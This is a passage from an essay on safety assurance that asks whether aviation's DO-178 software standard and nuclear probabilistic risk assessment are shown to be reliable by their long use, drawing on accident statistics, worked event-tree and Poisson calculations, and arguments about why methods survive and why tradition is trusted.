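- **The narrow claim:** software that passes DO-178 rarely departs from its requirements. The MAX is consistent with this claim. Rushby supports it when he reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors, although he relies on incident reports and anecdotes.
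- **The broad claim:** the whole process of approving aircraft lets through only software that is safe enough. The MAX is a false pass under this claim, and a very costly one.

The record supports the narrow claim fairly well. But people who cite aviation's safety usually want the broad claim, because they care whether aircraft crash, and the number of failures is no longer zero for that claim.

### Other explanations of the record

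Even the narrow claim may give DO-178 credit for the effects of other testing. Manufacturers test their software heavily in complete systems and whole aircraft, and most of this testing is separate from what the standard requires. Rushby thinks it plausible that this testing alone ensures that faulty software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To reach his estimate of one failure in 10 million, DO-178B would then only have to keep the chance of a dangerous fault at about one in 10,000. Someone who credited the standard with the whole crash-free record, and assumed that faulty software always fails, would put that chance at one in a billion. Rushby admits that his calculation takes shortcuts, but the two figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

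Careful developers are another explanation for aviation's safety record. Only a few companies build aircraft systems, and Rushby notes that most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Boeing and Airbus have also worked closely with their suppliers, so they are less likely to miss problems that involve more than one company's work.

Regulators' checks on developers' work may explain aviation's record, but this explanation is hard to separate from the developers' own competence. Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) describes how the FAA deputises manufacturers' engineers to do much of the checking. There were about three of these engineers for every member of the FAA's certification staff in 1980, and 11 in 1992. The FAA delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff didn't know the system well enough.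 Downer concludes that the FAA really assesses the people who build aircraft. Rushby views the arrangement more favourably because an insider may understand a system better than a visiting inspector. In either case, the quality of the oversight depends heavily on the quality of the companies.

Pilots may deserve some of the credit for aviation's safety record, as the flight near Perth illustrates. Daniels worries that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails, which would make past safety records a poor guide to future safety even if the software stayed equally good.

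Redundancy, or fitting more than one of a component, also helps, as long as the components don't fail together, as two pumps might in the same flood. But two copies of the same program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. Separate teams can write different versions, and Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found some benefit from this, though much less than if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Redundancy therefore protects an aircraft better against broken hardware than against bad software, unless the backup works in a different way.

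The total number of accidents can't show which of these explanations matters most, because all of them apply to almost every airliner. To isolate the effect of DO-178, a statistician would want some airliners built to the standard but without experienced manufacturers, trained pilots or accident investigators, and others with all of those but without the standard, and neither group exists.

The standard's levels allow some comparison between more and less assurance. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, which found no significant difference between level A and level B in the number of anomalies in the code. This is only weak evidence that the extra assurance achieved nothing. DO-178B had 66 objectives at level A and 65 at level B, with more independent checking at level A, so even an effective standard might produce only a small difference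 between them. An anomaly in code is also not necessarily dangerous. A comparison between levels A and D, which had 28 objectives, would be more informative.

### Downer's explanation: experience with stable designs

The most developed alternative explanation is that airliners are safe because manufacturers keep building similar ones and learning from their failures. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that the usual view of how airliners became reliable hides the practices that made them reliable.

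Downer set out the argument in more detail in an earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). It starts from the puzzle that regulators approve new airliners using tests and models that can't establish a reliability of one failure in a billion hours, yet most of the airliners turn out to be about as reliable as predicted. Even tests that look simple are open to dispute. To check that an engine can survive hitting birds, for instance, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. A pilots' association has objected that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude, while the FAA maintains that 200 knots puts more stress on the fan blades. There are similar disagreements about many other tests, and small errors matter when the reliability target is so high.

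Downer argues that regulators rely on how earlier aircraft performed, and not really on the tests. Once they are satisfied that the changes won't make things worse, they expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because the designs change slowly. Manufacturers put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised large savings in weight and fuel.

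Predicting reliability therefore takes a stable design and a lot of service experience, and achieving it also takes a willingness to learn from failures. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress at the corners of the rectangular windows had cracked the fuselage. Pressure tests had missed the problem. Airliners have had rounded windows since. Such a specific lesson is useful only while manufacturers keep building the same kind of aircraft.

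Downer uses Concorde as a contrast. It flew more than twice as fast as today's airliners and needed new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved. Only 14 entered service, and they had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, an accident rate at least ten times that of ordinary airliners. This supports his argument, but only weakly, because the rate is based on one crash. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

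The argument also fits airframes better than software. Rushby notes that the amount of software on aircraft has tended to double every two years, which would mean a thousandfold increase in 20 years. A wing that resembles the last one will probably behave like it, but a small change to a program can have a large effect. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large software systems, after many rounds of fixes, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Defenders of Downer's view could reply that the software's tasks are much more stable than its code. An autopilot still has to hold an altitude and a heading, and engineers know many of the ways it can go wrong. This would help explain why faults so often lie in the requirements for new functions or unusual situations.

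The 737 MAX was a modification of a design from the 1960s, so a design that is stable on paper is not necessarily safe. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay on the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Downer argues that regulators can demand closer scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. Managers have to judge what counts as one, often when the safer choice is expensive and hard to justify with numbers. Early evidence suggested that somebody had failed to fit the bolts that secured the panel. Downer takes this and the MAX crashes as a sign that Boeing's culture had changed.

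If Downer is right, Boeing provides a rough natural experiment. DO-178 remained in force while the company's culture got worse, and its safety record seems to have worsened too. That would suggest the standard depends on a good company culture and can't replace it. The evidence is weak, because it consists of a few events at one manufacturer, and the missing bolts had nothing to do with software. Downer also warns against drawing large conclusions from a small sample.

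### Four meanings of "works"

Much of the disagreement about credit comes from an unclear question. Graydon and Holloway found no widely accepted definition of what it means for a software standard to "work", and they sort the possible definitions into four groups:

- **Limiting uncertainty.** If software meets the standard, people can be confident, within known limits, that it is safe or that it behaves as specified. Each of the standard's requirements is a filter that may catch faults the others miss.
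- **Preventing particular mistakes.** Developers who use the standard make fewer mistakes of a known kind, or catch more of them.
- **Promoting competence.** The standard teaches developers good practice, or keeps out companies that can't do the work.
- **Giving certifiers a tool.** The standard gives a certifier the power to refuse approval until the developer adopts a safer design or better practices.

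Approving an aircraft because its software complies with DO-178C relies on the standard to limit uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway think many people also mean this when they say a standard works, but they conclude that too little is known to say whether any standard limits uncertainty. DO-178C is meant to provide an "acceptable level of confidence", but it doesn't give a number for that level. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which developers find defects. The standard's stated reason, quoted in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Holloway, 2015), is that the available methods don't produce results people can trust.

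There is better evidence that the method prevents particular mistakes. If programming errors almost never cause incidents, something is catching them, and it may plausibly be a standard that requires developers to test the code against its requirements. But protection against known mistakes can become useless when technology changes. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule against most backward jumps in a program. The rule might have prevented errors in assembly language, where programmers write each jump themselves, but it doesn't apply to most modern languages.

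The other two meanings change the argument about what deserves credit for the safety record. If DO-178 taught developers to be careful, or kept careless companies out of the market, then developers' care is part of how the standard works rather than a rival explanation. The same is true of strict oversight, because the standard gives the overseers their power. A critic who removes the effect of good developers and good regulators before judging DO-178 may be removing the standard's main benefits.

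Whichever definition people choose, the argument from history still faces Graydon and Holloway's objections that a third factor could explain both compliance and safety, and that nobody has measured how closely the two go together. They add that a standard could deal with every known problem and still not be enough. For example, testing is worthless if developers lose track of which version of the software they tested, so a good standard should require them to keep track. But listing necessary precautions doesn't show that they are sufficient together. Graydon and Holloway say that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one unless somebody collects the data needed to learn from it.

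### The case for keeping everything

Defenders of current practice can reasonably argue that because nobody knows which part of it makes airliners safe, nobody should remove any of it. The practice as a whole has an excellent record, even counting the 737 MAX crashes. Keeping an objective that does nothing wastes money, but if the industry drops one that matters, people may die, and serious failures are so rare that it could take years for anyone to notice the mistake.

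Daniels makes this argument against people who want to save money by eliminating some of DO-178B's objectives. Rushby gives an example of a harmless-looking change that could go wrong. For level A software, the standard requires tests that exercise the decisions in the code particularly thoroughly, and developers have to derive those tests from the requirements. The rule's obvious purpose is to test the code well, but it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because vague ones wouldn't produce enough tests, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. Switching to a new technique that tested the code equally well could unintentionally lose both of these benefits.

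Holloway and Graydon recount that the committee behind DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all the standard's objectives were necessary but agreed much less about why. When members tried to write a full rationale, some of their disagreements were intense. A critic could say this makes the objectives look arbitrary. A defender could answer that experienced engineers often know a precaution matters before they can explain why, and that aviation's safety record is good evidence that their collective judgment is sound.

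The defenders' argument is convincing as advice to the aviation industry. But it applies to the whole practice, including the manufacturers' experience, the investigators, the pilots and the slow pace of design change as well as DO-178. The industry has not kept all of these constant. In 2011, Rushby was concerned that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies without a tradition of safety and supervising their suppliers less closely. Anyone who accepts the argument for keeping every objective in the standard should object just as strongly to those changes.

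The same argument gives little support for using DO-178 in another field without the rest of aviation's practice. That would be a large-scale version of what Daniels warns against, dropping parts of a system without knowing which ones matter. Holloway and Graydon think that adopting DO-178C alone would work poorly in fields where software developers write their own requirements, since the standard depends on someone else having already worked out what the software must do to be safe.

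## What nuclear operating experience shows about risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how often a plant will have an accident. Unlike DO-178, which makes no predictions to check against the record of airliners, this method gives a number that can be checked against operating experience. The world's reactors have run long enough to have had several serious accidents, and core melts are unlikely to go unnoticed. If long use exposes unreliable assurance methods, it should have exposed any serious weakness in this one.

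### From a power cut to a damaged core

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines core damage as fuel damage so severe that the fuel's radioactive material could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Analysts use event trees to estimate how often core damage will happen.

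Take an invented reactor that loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average. It shuts down, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling. Two diesel generators should start, and on one occasion in 200 both fail. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam can then cool the core until the batteries that control it run out, but one time in 20 the pump fails too. If the pump works, the operators have several hours to restore power, and they fail one time in 50. If it doesn't, they have about an hour and fail half the time. The event tree has five branches:

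| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | Outcome | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 49,750 |
| Fail | Works | Yes | Core safe | 233 |
| Fail | Works | No | Core damage | 4.75 |
| Fail | Fails | Yes | Core safe | 6.25 |
| Fail | Fails | No | Core damage | 6.25 |

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Each figure in the last column is the product of the other figures in its row. For the bottom row, 1/20 × 1/200 × 1/20 × 1/2 is 6.25 in a million. The two rows that end in core damage add up to 11 in a million, or about one accident every 91,000 reactor-years.

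A full assessment does the same for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, and adds up the frequencies of thousands of sequences. Siu and colleagues found that recent estimates for 61 US reactors ranged from about 4 to 100 accidents per million reactor-years. The average was about 50, or one accident every 20,000 reactor-years.

Operating experience supports many of the inputs to nuclear risk assessments. According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC has compared analysts' assumed failure rates for selected components with operating records and found them generally consistent. Estimates for whole safety systems agreed reasonably well with the records for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data on the fifth. Early analysts had to rely on expert judgment to estimate how often some starting events happen, and later data showed that the experts had been too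 pessimistic.

But accurate inputs can still give a wrong total if the tree lacks a branch. Suppose one in 500 power cuts at the invented reactor comes from a flood that also ruins the diesels, the pump and the switchgear. This sequence alone would damage the core 100 times per million reactor-years. The true core damage frequency would be ten times the calculated one, even though the figures in the tree were accurate for every power cut without a flood.

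Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami disabled the backup generators, according to Fire Engineering's *The Fukushima Daiichi Explosion and Fire Probabilistic Safety Analysis*.

### How the first big study fared

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) found that smaller pipe breaks could contribute more to a nuclear plant's risk than the worst break the plant was designed to survive. It also found that operators' mistakes and shared causes of failure deserved much more attention. These findings contradicted what most nuclear engineers then believed, as they had concentrated on the worst break.

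The NRC asked a committee to review the study. In 1978 the committee called for more use of operating data, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The committee also wanted analysts to examine actual events that could have led to accidents the way the study had examined imagined ones, and to submit the results to peer review.

The next year, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost coolant through it, much as it would have through a small broken pipe, and the core was badly damaged. This counts in favour of the study, which had drawn attention to small leaks. The study did less well on fire. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was one of the most dangerous events of the decade, but according to Siu and colleagues, the study analysed it only cursorily. Analysts later developed detailed fire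 models.

### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

The world's reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 417 operating reactors in July 2026, so the total grows by about 400 reactor-years a year. The three accidents usually used as evidence are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima.

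If accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k accidents is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

At a rate of one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number over 20,000 reactor-years is 0.2. The chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. At a rate of one in 10,000, the expected number is 2 and the chance of three or more is 32%.

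A claim that the world's reactors average one accident in 100,000 reactor-years is therefore almost certainly wrong, but a rate of one in 10,000 fits the record easily. If the recent US average of one in 20,000 held for the whole world, the chance of three or more accidents would be 8%, which is weak evidence against the estimate but does not refute it.

So experience can expose an unreliable estimate, but only slowly. Suppose every assessment in the world put the chance of an accident at one in 100,000 per reactor per year, and the true rate was ten times higher. With 417 reactors, the first accident would take 24 years on average. Defenders of the assessments could reasonably call it bad luck, because even at the lower rate there would be a 10% chance of an accident in that time. Over about 48 years we would expect two accidents, while the lower rate would give less than a 2% chance of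 that many. It would therefore take about half a century to notice that the method was wrong, even though people would notice each accident at once.

### Which accidents count?

The three accidents damaged five cores, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Critics and defenders disagree about whether to count those three separately. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so an estimate of the average should include all five cores, which gives one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years. But when testing whether the record could be bad luck, it is better to count Fukushima as one accident, because the Poisson formula assumes independent events and one tsunami struck all three reactors.

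The choice of reactors makes an even bigger difference. Siu and colleagues collected several estimates published after Fukushima and made one of their own for the United States. They include:

| What the estimate counts | Events | Reactor-years | One event per |
|---|---|---|---|
| All damaged cores at reactors ever connected to a grid, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
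| The same kind of count without the doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| Reactors in accidents with the highest official severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| US light water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |
| Boiling water reactors with the same general types of containment as Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 |

The rate in the last row is the highest but also the least trustworthy. The calculation treats three reactors hit by one tsunami as independent. It also covers a group of reactors that people had a reason to single out only after the accident, which biases the rate upward.

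*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures accidents by their cost in dollars instead of counting damaged cores, and it covers the whole fuel cycle. This gives a count more than three times as high as the official severity scale does. The larger sample improves the statistics, but many of the accidents in it are irrelevant to the core damage frequency that a reactor's risk assessment estimates.

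### The defence that no two plants are alike

Siu and colleagues object to all such averages because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as interchangeable and ignores how each plant has changed over time. On this view, the Chernobyl accident provides very little evidence about the risk of a reactor in Ohio. In the United States alone, the assessed risks of boiling water reactors differ by a factor of about 20, depending on things such as the number of backup generators and the local hazards. Operators have also changed their plants after accidents and after risk assessments.

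This is a fair objection to using the world average for one plant. It also means that operating experience has been a much easier test of the US estimates. If the recent US average had applied throughout the 3,840 reactor-years in the table, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.19, and the chance of at least one would have been about 17%. Three Mile Island doesn't refute that average, but it hardly supports it either, since most of the assessments behind the average date from 2008 or later and describe plants that operators had improved.

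Defenders also point out that an assessment covers only the causes in its scope. Some leave out earthquakes and external floods, and the US figures above apply only to reactors running at power. A French study found that under some conditions a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage while shut down or at low power as when running at power. An accident from an excluded cause doesn't show that the analysts made a mistake. But people who live near the plant care about the total risk, which an assessment with a narrow scope doesn't measure.

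Siu and colleagues add that a risk assessment doesn't predict the next accident, just as knowing that seven is the most likely total of two dice doesn't tell a gambler that the next throw will be a seven. This is correct for a single accident. But a gambler who threw double six several times in a row would start to suspect the dice were unfair, and Siu and colleagues accept that large gaps between the statistics and the assessments should prompt analysts to re-examine their usual models.

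### Learning from near-misses

Near-misses are more common than accidents, so regulators can learn from them sooner. In the invented reactor, both diesels fail during a power cut about once in 4,000 reactor-years. The chance that this leads to core damage is 1/20 × 1/2 + 19/20 × 1/50, or 4.4%, so both diesels should fail about 23 times for each core damaged in this way. If these failures happened much more often than expected across a fleet, regulators would see the problem long before a core was damaged.

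The NRC looks for such warnings in its accident sequence precursor programme, which it set up after the 1978 review and Three Mile Island. Its analysts take a real event and calculate the chance that, given what failed, the remaining equipment and operators would also have failed to protect the core. If a plant had a broken generator for three months but never needed it, they calculate how much the fault added to the chance of core damage over those months. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that an event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

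Analysts can estimate core damage frequency by adding up the chance of core damage that each event carried and dividing by the reactor-years. If a fleet ran for 1,000 reactor-years with no accidents but had two events that each carried a 1% chance of core damage, the estimate would be 0.02/1,000, or one accident in 50,000 reactor-years. The absence of accidents alone would support only an upper bound of about one accident in 330 reactor-years.

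The first results came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, which identified 52 significant events from 1969 to 1979. It estimated the core damage frequency at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, according to NRC staff. Three Mile Island, the cable fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California contributed heavily to that estimate. The NRC (1983) described the study as controversial because the figure was so high, and a nuclear industry institute assembled a team to review it.

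The same study found that many of its frequencies for starting events and failure rates for safety functions were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's. Errors within that range can still combine into a much larger one, because they multiply along a branch of an event tree. If three factors are each three times too low, their product is 27 times too low.

The feedback was fast. A follow-up, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered only 1980 and 1981 and already indicated a lower core damage frequency. The NRC's list of significant precursors, revised in July 2024, contains 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since, at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated and the emergency cooling equipment also had problems. Davis-Besse accounts for four of the 16 events, which supports Siu and colleagues' point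 that plants differ.

In the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme. He takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that operators and the NRC are managing risk effectively. But two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the average depends heavily on whether one or two bad events fall within the decade. According to the NRC, the Browns Ferry fire accounted for 93% of the total risk in 1975.

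Near-misses also aren't a fully independent test, because the NRC uses risk assessment models to decide how near each one was. If a model omits a way for several barriers to fail together, it will make some near-misses look safer than they were. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts must judge those separately. The NRC (1999) described the programme as a partial check on the accident sequences that assessments predict. It probably works best when an event surprises everyone, as the fire did, because analysts can then add what the models were missing.

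### When several teams assess the same risk

An easier test, which doesn't require waiting for an accident, is to give several teams the same problem. If their answers differ by a factor of 1,000, at least some must be badly wrong.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched for evidence about quantitative risk assessment, the family of methods that includes the nuclear version. They found three sets of exercises in which teams from different countries used the same source data to assess the same reference plants and scenarios. The teams' estimates of the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release commonly differed by more than a factor of 1,000. In the worst case they differed by a factor of about a million, as if one team expected the accident once a century and another expected it once in 100 million years. Rae and colleagues conclude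 that the claim that such assessments give an accurate total is false.

These exercises concerned gas rather than reactor cores, and the teams could choose their own methods. Nuclear analysts have detailed standards and decades of shared data on components, so they would probably agree more closely. Even so, Rae and colleagues point out that comparing teams can refute a claim of accuracy but can't confirm it. If all the analysts followed a standard that neglected tsunamis, for example, they would agree on an estimate of risk that was too low.

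They treat the method's usefulness as a separate question. A team can get the total badly wrong and still discover that a plant needs another pump. George Apostolakis, who later became an NRC commissioner and started the project that led to Siu and colleagues' report, defended risk assessment on these grounds in 2004 but chose not to defend the totals. Rae and colleagues believe that a well-conducted assessment probably helps people design safer systems, but they found no controlled test of whether it helps more than a similar analysis without numbers. In an earlier paper, *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (2012), they argued that any benefit might come from looking systematically for dangers rather than calculating probabilities.

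The Reactor Safety Study's warning about small leaks is decent evidence that the search for accident causes is useful. There is also a good case for using the risk estimates to compare two versions of one plant. If an analyst forgets the flood in the invented reactor, both versions will look too safe by the same amount, and the estimated difference between them will still be right. The comparison fails when the change affects the forgotten cause, for example if the operator moves the diesel generators to the basement, where a flood could reach them.

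### The number for one plant

A regulator deciding whether a particular plant is safe enough needs to know its total accident frequency, and the plant's own history is almost no help in estimating it. Suppose the operator estimates 50 accidents per million reactor-years and the plant then runs for 40 years without one. If the true frequency were 100 times higher, the plant would still have had an 82% chance of no accidents in that time. Rae and colleagues call such a record "negligible evidence" that an assessment was correct.

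The analysts themselves may be very unsure of their estimates. In one example from Siu and colleagues, an assessor is 90% confident that a plant's core damage frequency lies between 1 and 100 in a million. The mean of the assessor's probability distribution is 27 in a million, and regulators compare only this mean with their limits. Most of the recent US estimates did not include a calculated range.

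Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is no more than 50 in a million per reactor-year would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, three times the combined operating time of all the world's reactors. The operator could count other plants' safe years only by assuming that those plants are like this one, and defenders of risk assessment reject that assumption when critics bring up Fukushima.

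## Why a method can stay in use without being reliable

Nuclear regulators have relied on probabilistic risk assessment for decades, even though experience can't confirm its estimate for any single plant. Its long use could still be evidence that it is reliable, even without a count of accidents, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people drop unreliable methods.

### Two chances of survival

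Suppose half of all new assurance methods are reliable. Let R be the chance that a reliable method is still in use after some number of years, and U the chance that an unreliable one is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a method still in use is reliable is

R / (R + U)

If 90% of reliable methods (R) and 80% of unreliable ones (U) stay in use, then out of 100 of each, 90 reliable and 80 unreliable methods remain. A method still in use has a 90/170 chance of being reliable, or about 53%, which is only three percentage points above the initial 50%. If U is 10% instead, only 10 unreliable methods remain, and the chance rises to 90%.

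R is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what happens to bad methods. People who argue from survival usually cite good methods that lasted. They would do better to list bad methods that people abandoned and say how long that took.

Unreliable methods can even stay in use more often than reliable ones (U > R), because a method that approves nearly everything is cheap and manufacturers rarely object to it. If half of new methods are reliable, and 95% of the unreliable ones but only 80% of the reliable ones stay in use, a method still in use has a 46% chance of being reliable, slightly lower than the 50% chance for a new one.

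People who don't start at 50% can multiply their odds by R/U. Someone who is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. If R is 90% and U is 80%, those odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

Years of use are evidence that a method is reliable only if people drop unreliable methods faster than reliable ones. The table shows the probability that a method still in use is reliable, assuming that people drop 1% of the reliable methods each year.

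| Unreliable methods dropped each year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 53% | 56% | 62% |
| 5% | 60% | 74% | 89% |

In the top row, 500 years of use would be no better than 50.

### How people come to drop a bad method

For survival to count as evidence, unreliability itself has to make people drop a method. That takes four steps:

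- The method's false passes cause failures that people can see.
- Someone traces those failures to the method, and not just to a careless operator or a bad supplier.
- People have tried a rival method, so they have something to compare it with and switch to.
- The people in charge give up the failing method.

Because all four steps have to happen, their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, people will drop only 41% of unreliable methods, and the other 59% will survive. Methods also disappear for unrelated reasons, but this doesn't affect the comparison if it is equally likely for reliable and unreliable ones. Survival then raises confidence that a method is reliable from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.59), or about 63%. Raising it to 90% would require each step to have a chance of about 97%.

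Some methods come close to this. If a plumber's test for leaky joints doesn't work, water comes through the ceiling within days, the customer calls the plumber, and the plumber can switch to another test. A leak test that plumbers have used for 50 years is therefore probably a good one.

Safety assurance for aircraft and reactors does much worse at every step. Serious accidents are too rare to expose a bad method quickly. When one happens, as with the 737 MAX, people can reasonably disagree about whether the software standard was at fault. A rival method is seldom available for comparison, because nearly all airliners go through the same process. When people are disappointed with a method, a committee usually revises it under the same name.

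### What else keeps a method in use

Methods can also last for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as a law that requires them. Suppose unreliable methods normally have a 10% chance of surviving and reliable ones 90%, but the law makes nine in ten methods permanent, whatever their quality. Now 99% of reliable methods survive and 91% of unreliable ones, so a method's survival raises confidence in its reliability only from 50% to 52%. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for choosing the method they required. If so, those reasons are the evidence, and anyone can examine them without considering how long the method has been used.

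Switching methods also costs money, and regulators' rules sometimes add to the cost. The FAA's condition for reusing a software process is that it has already produced software for a certified product, so a new process can't qualify, however good it is. If a company's engineers and its regulator's inspectors all learned the same method, a new one also has to be enough of an improvement to justify retraining both groups.

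Fear of blame can also keep a method in use. After an accident, a manager who followed the usual method can say that everyone does it this way, but one who chose an unusual method has to defend the choice, perhaps in court. A cautious manager might therefore keep the usual method even while believing that the other one would prevent more accidents.

The building industry provides some evidence of these pressures. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied safety work that takes up time without making anyone safer. They describe earlier research which found that companies can add safety tasks more easily than they can remove them. An accident or outside pressure often prompts a new task, but companies have few occasions to ask whether an old one is useful. Other research they cite traces useless work in construction to overlapping regulations, clients' audits, blame-shifting,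 and paperwork that companies produce to defend themselves.

Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and observed work on 11 building sites. They found some safety work that had little inherent value, and a lot that would have been useful if companies had designed or delivered it better. The study relied on practitioners' judgement and observation and didn't measure each task's effect on injuries, so it is better evidence about why useless work persists than about how much of it there is. Raheemy and colleagues also say nobody has yet established a direct causal link between clutter and serious accidents.

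### The Lindy effect

Some people treat age itself as a sign of quality, and they can cite the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot described it in 1982, and Nassim Taleb popularised it in *Antifragile* (2012), where he treated a long life as an indicator of robustness.

The usual version assumes that lifetimes follow a power law. If a method has reached age t, its chance of lasting to some later age s is (t/s)^a, where a higher exponent a means that methods disappear sooner. Adding up this chance over all later ages gives the expected remaining life:

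∫ (t/s)^a ds, from s = t to infinity, = t/(a − 1)

In *The Lindy effect*, Cook (2012) gives the expected total life of something that has lasted t years as at/(a − 1), where a is the exponent. Subtracting the t years already passed leaves an expected remaining life of t/(a − 1). The exponent has to be above 1, or the average is infinite.

When a is 2, a method's expected remaining life equals its current age. Failure mode and effects analysis dates from 1949, so in 2026 its expected remaining life would be 77 years if a is 2, and about 38 years if a is 3. These averages are high because a few methods would last for centuries. When a is 2, half of all methods that reach the age of 77 would fall out of use within another 32 years.

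*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can appear when nothing is getting more robust, so Taleb's reading, that old things are robust because they have withstood so many shocks, is only one possible explanation. Suppose a thing has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program that hasn't failed, t0/(t0 + t), then applies to the thing's survival, so the longer it lasts, the longer an observer should expect it to last, although its yearly risk hasn't changed. Ord also finds that the effect can appear for things that become more fragile with age, unless their yearly risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

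For an assurance method, the lifetime in the formula ends when people stop using the method, not when it approves something dangerous. Suppose there are 100 methods, 50 required by law and 50 voluntary, and half of each group is reliable. Each year people drop 1% of the compulsory methods and 10% of the voluntary ones, regardless of reliability. At the start, a method's average chance of being dropped within a year is 5.5%. After 30 years, about 37 compulsory methods and two voluntary ones are left, and the average chance has fallen to 1.5%. The surviving methods are more likely to stay in use than the original group was, which is the Lindy effect, but we should still expect only half of them to be reliable.

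Age alone is a rough guide even to future use. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its current age to 39 times that age. Ord reports that Gott tried this on 44 Broadway plays, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within the range. But the range is so wide that this success isn't very impressive. For the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, the range was about 3 to 4,800 more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that anyone could have guessed a similarly wide range without any analysis and been right.

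### The case for trusting tradition

Defenders of tradition have a better argument than age alone. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over generations. An old institution reflects the results of many trials that no living person remembers. A clever reformer can easily see the institution's drawbacks, but not the disasters it prevents.

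Friedrich Hayek argued that useful rules can spread and survive without anyone planning it. In his view, people follow many rules whose purpose they can't state. Groups with useful rules prosper and grow, other groups copy them, and harmful rules die out with the groups that keep them. He concluded that asking people to justify each rule before they follow it would throw away most of what a society knows, because much of that knowledge was never in anybody's head.

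G. K. Chesterton gave the practical advice in a story about a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for the fence and wants to remove it. A wiser one won't let him until he finds out why somebody built it, because there was probably a reason and it may still apply.

An engineer could say much the same about an old hazard checklist. Somebody may have added an item after an accident that nobody at the company now remembers, and the item may look pointless only because it has worked. Raheemy and colleagues want companies to get rid of useless safety work, but they also warn that removing too much could weaken protection.

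This is a good argument for keeping item 14, but not for believing that the whole checklist is enough. Chesterton's advice is about removing existing rules, so it also gives no reason to adopt the same rules in another field, where the hazards may be different.

Hayek's account supports a conclusion about quality only where there is competition, meaning that groups follow different rules and those with worse rules do visibly worse. This may be true of trading customs that thousands of towns tried in different forms, but it is much less true of an assurance method that a whole industry adopted at once.

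### Why scientific theories survive

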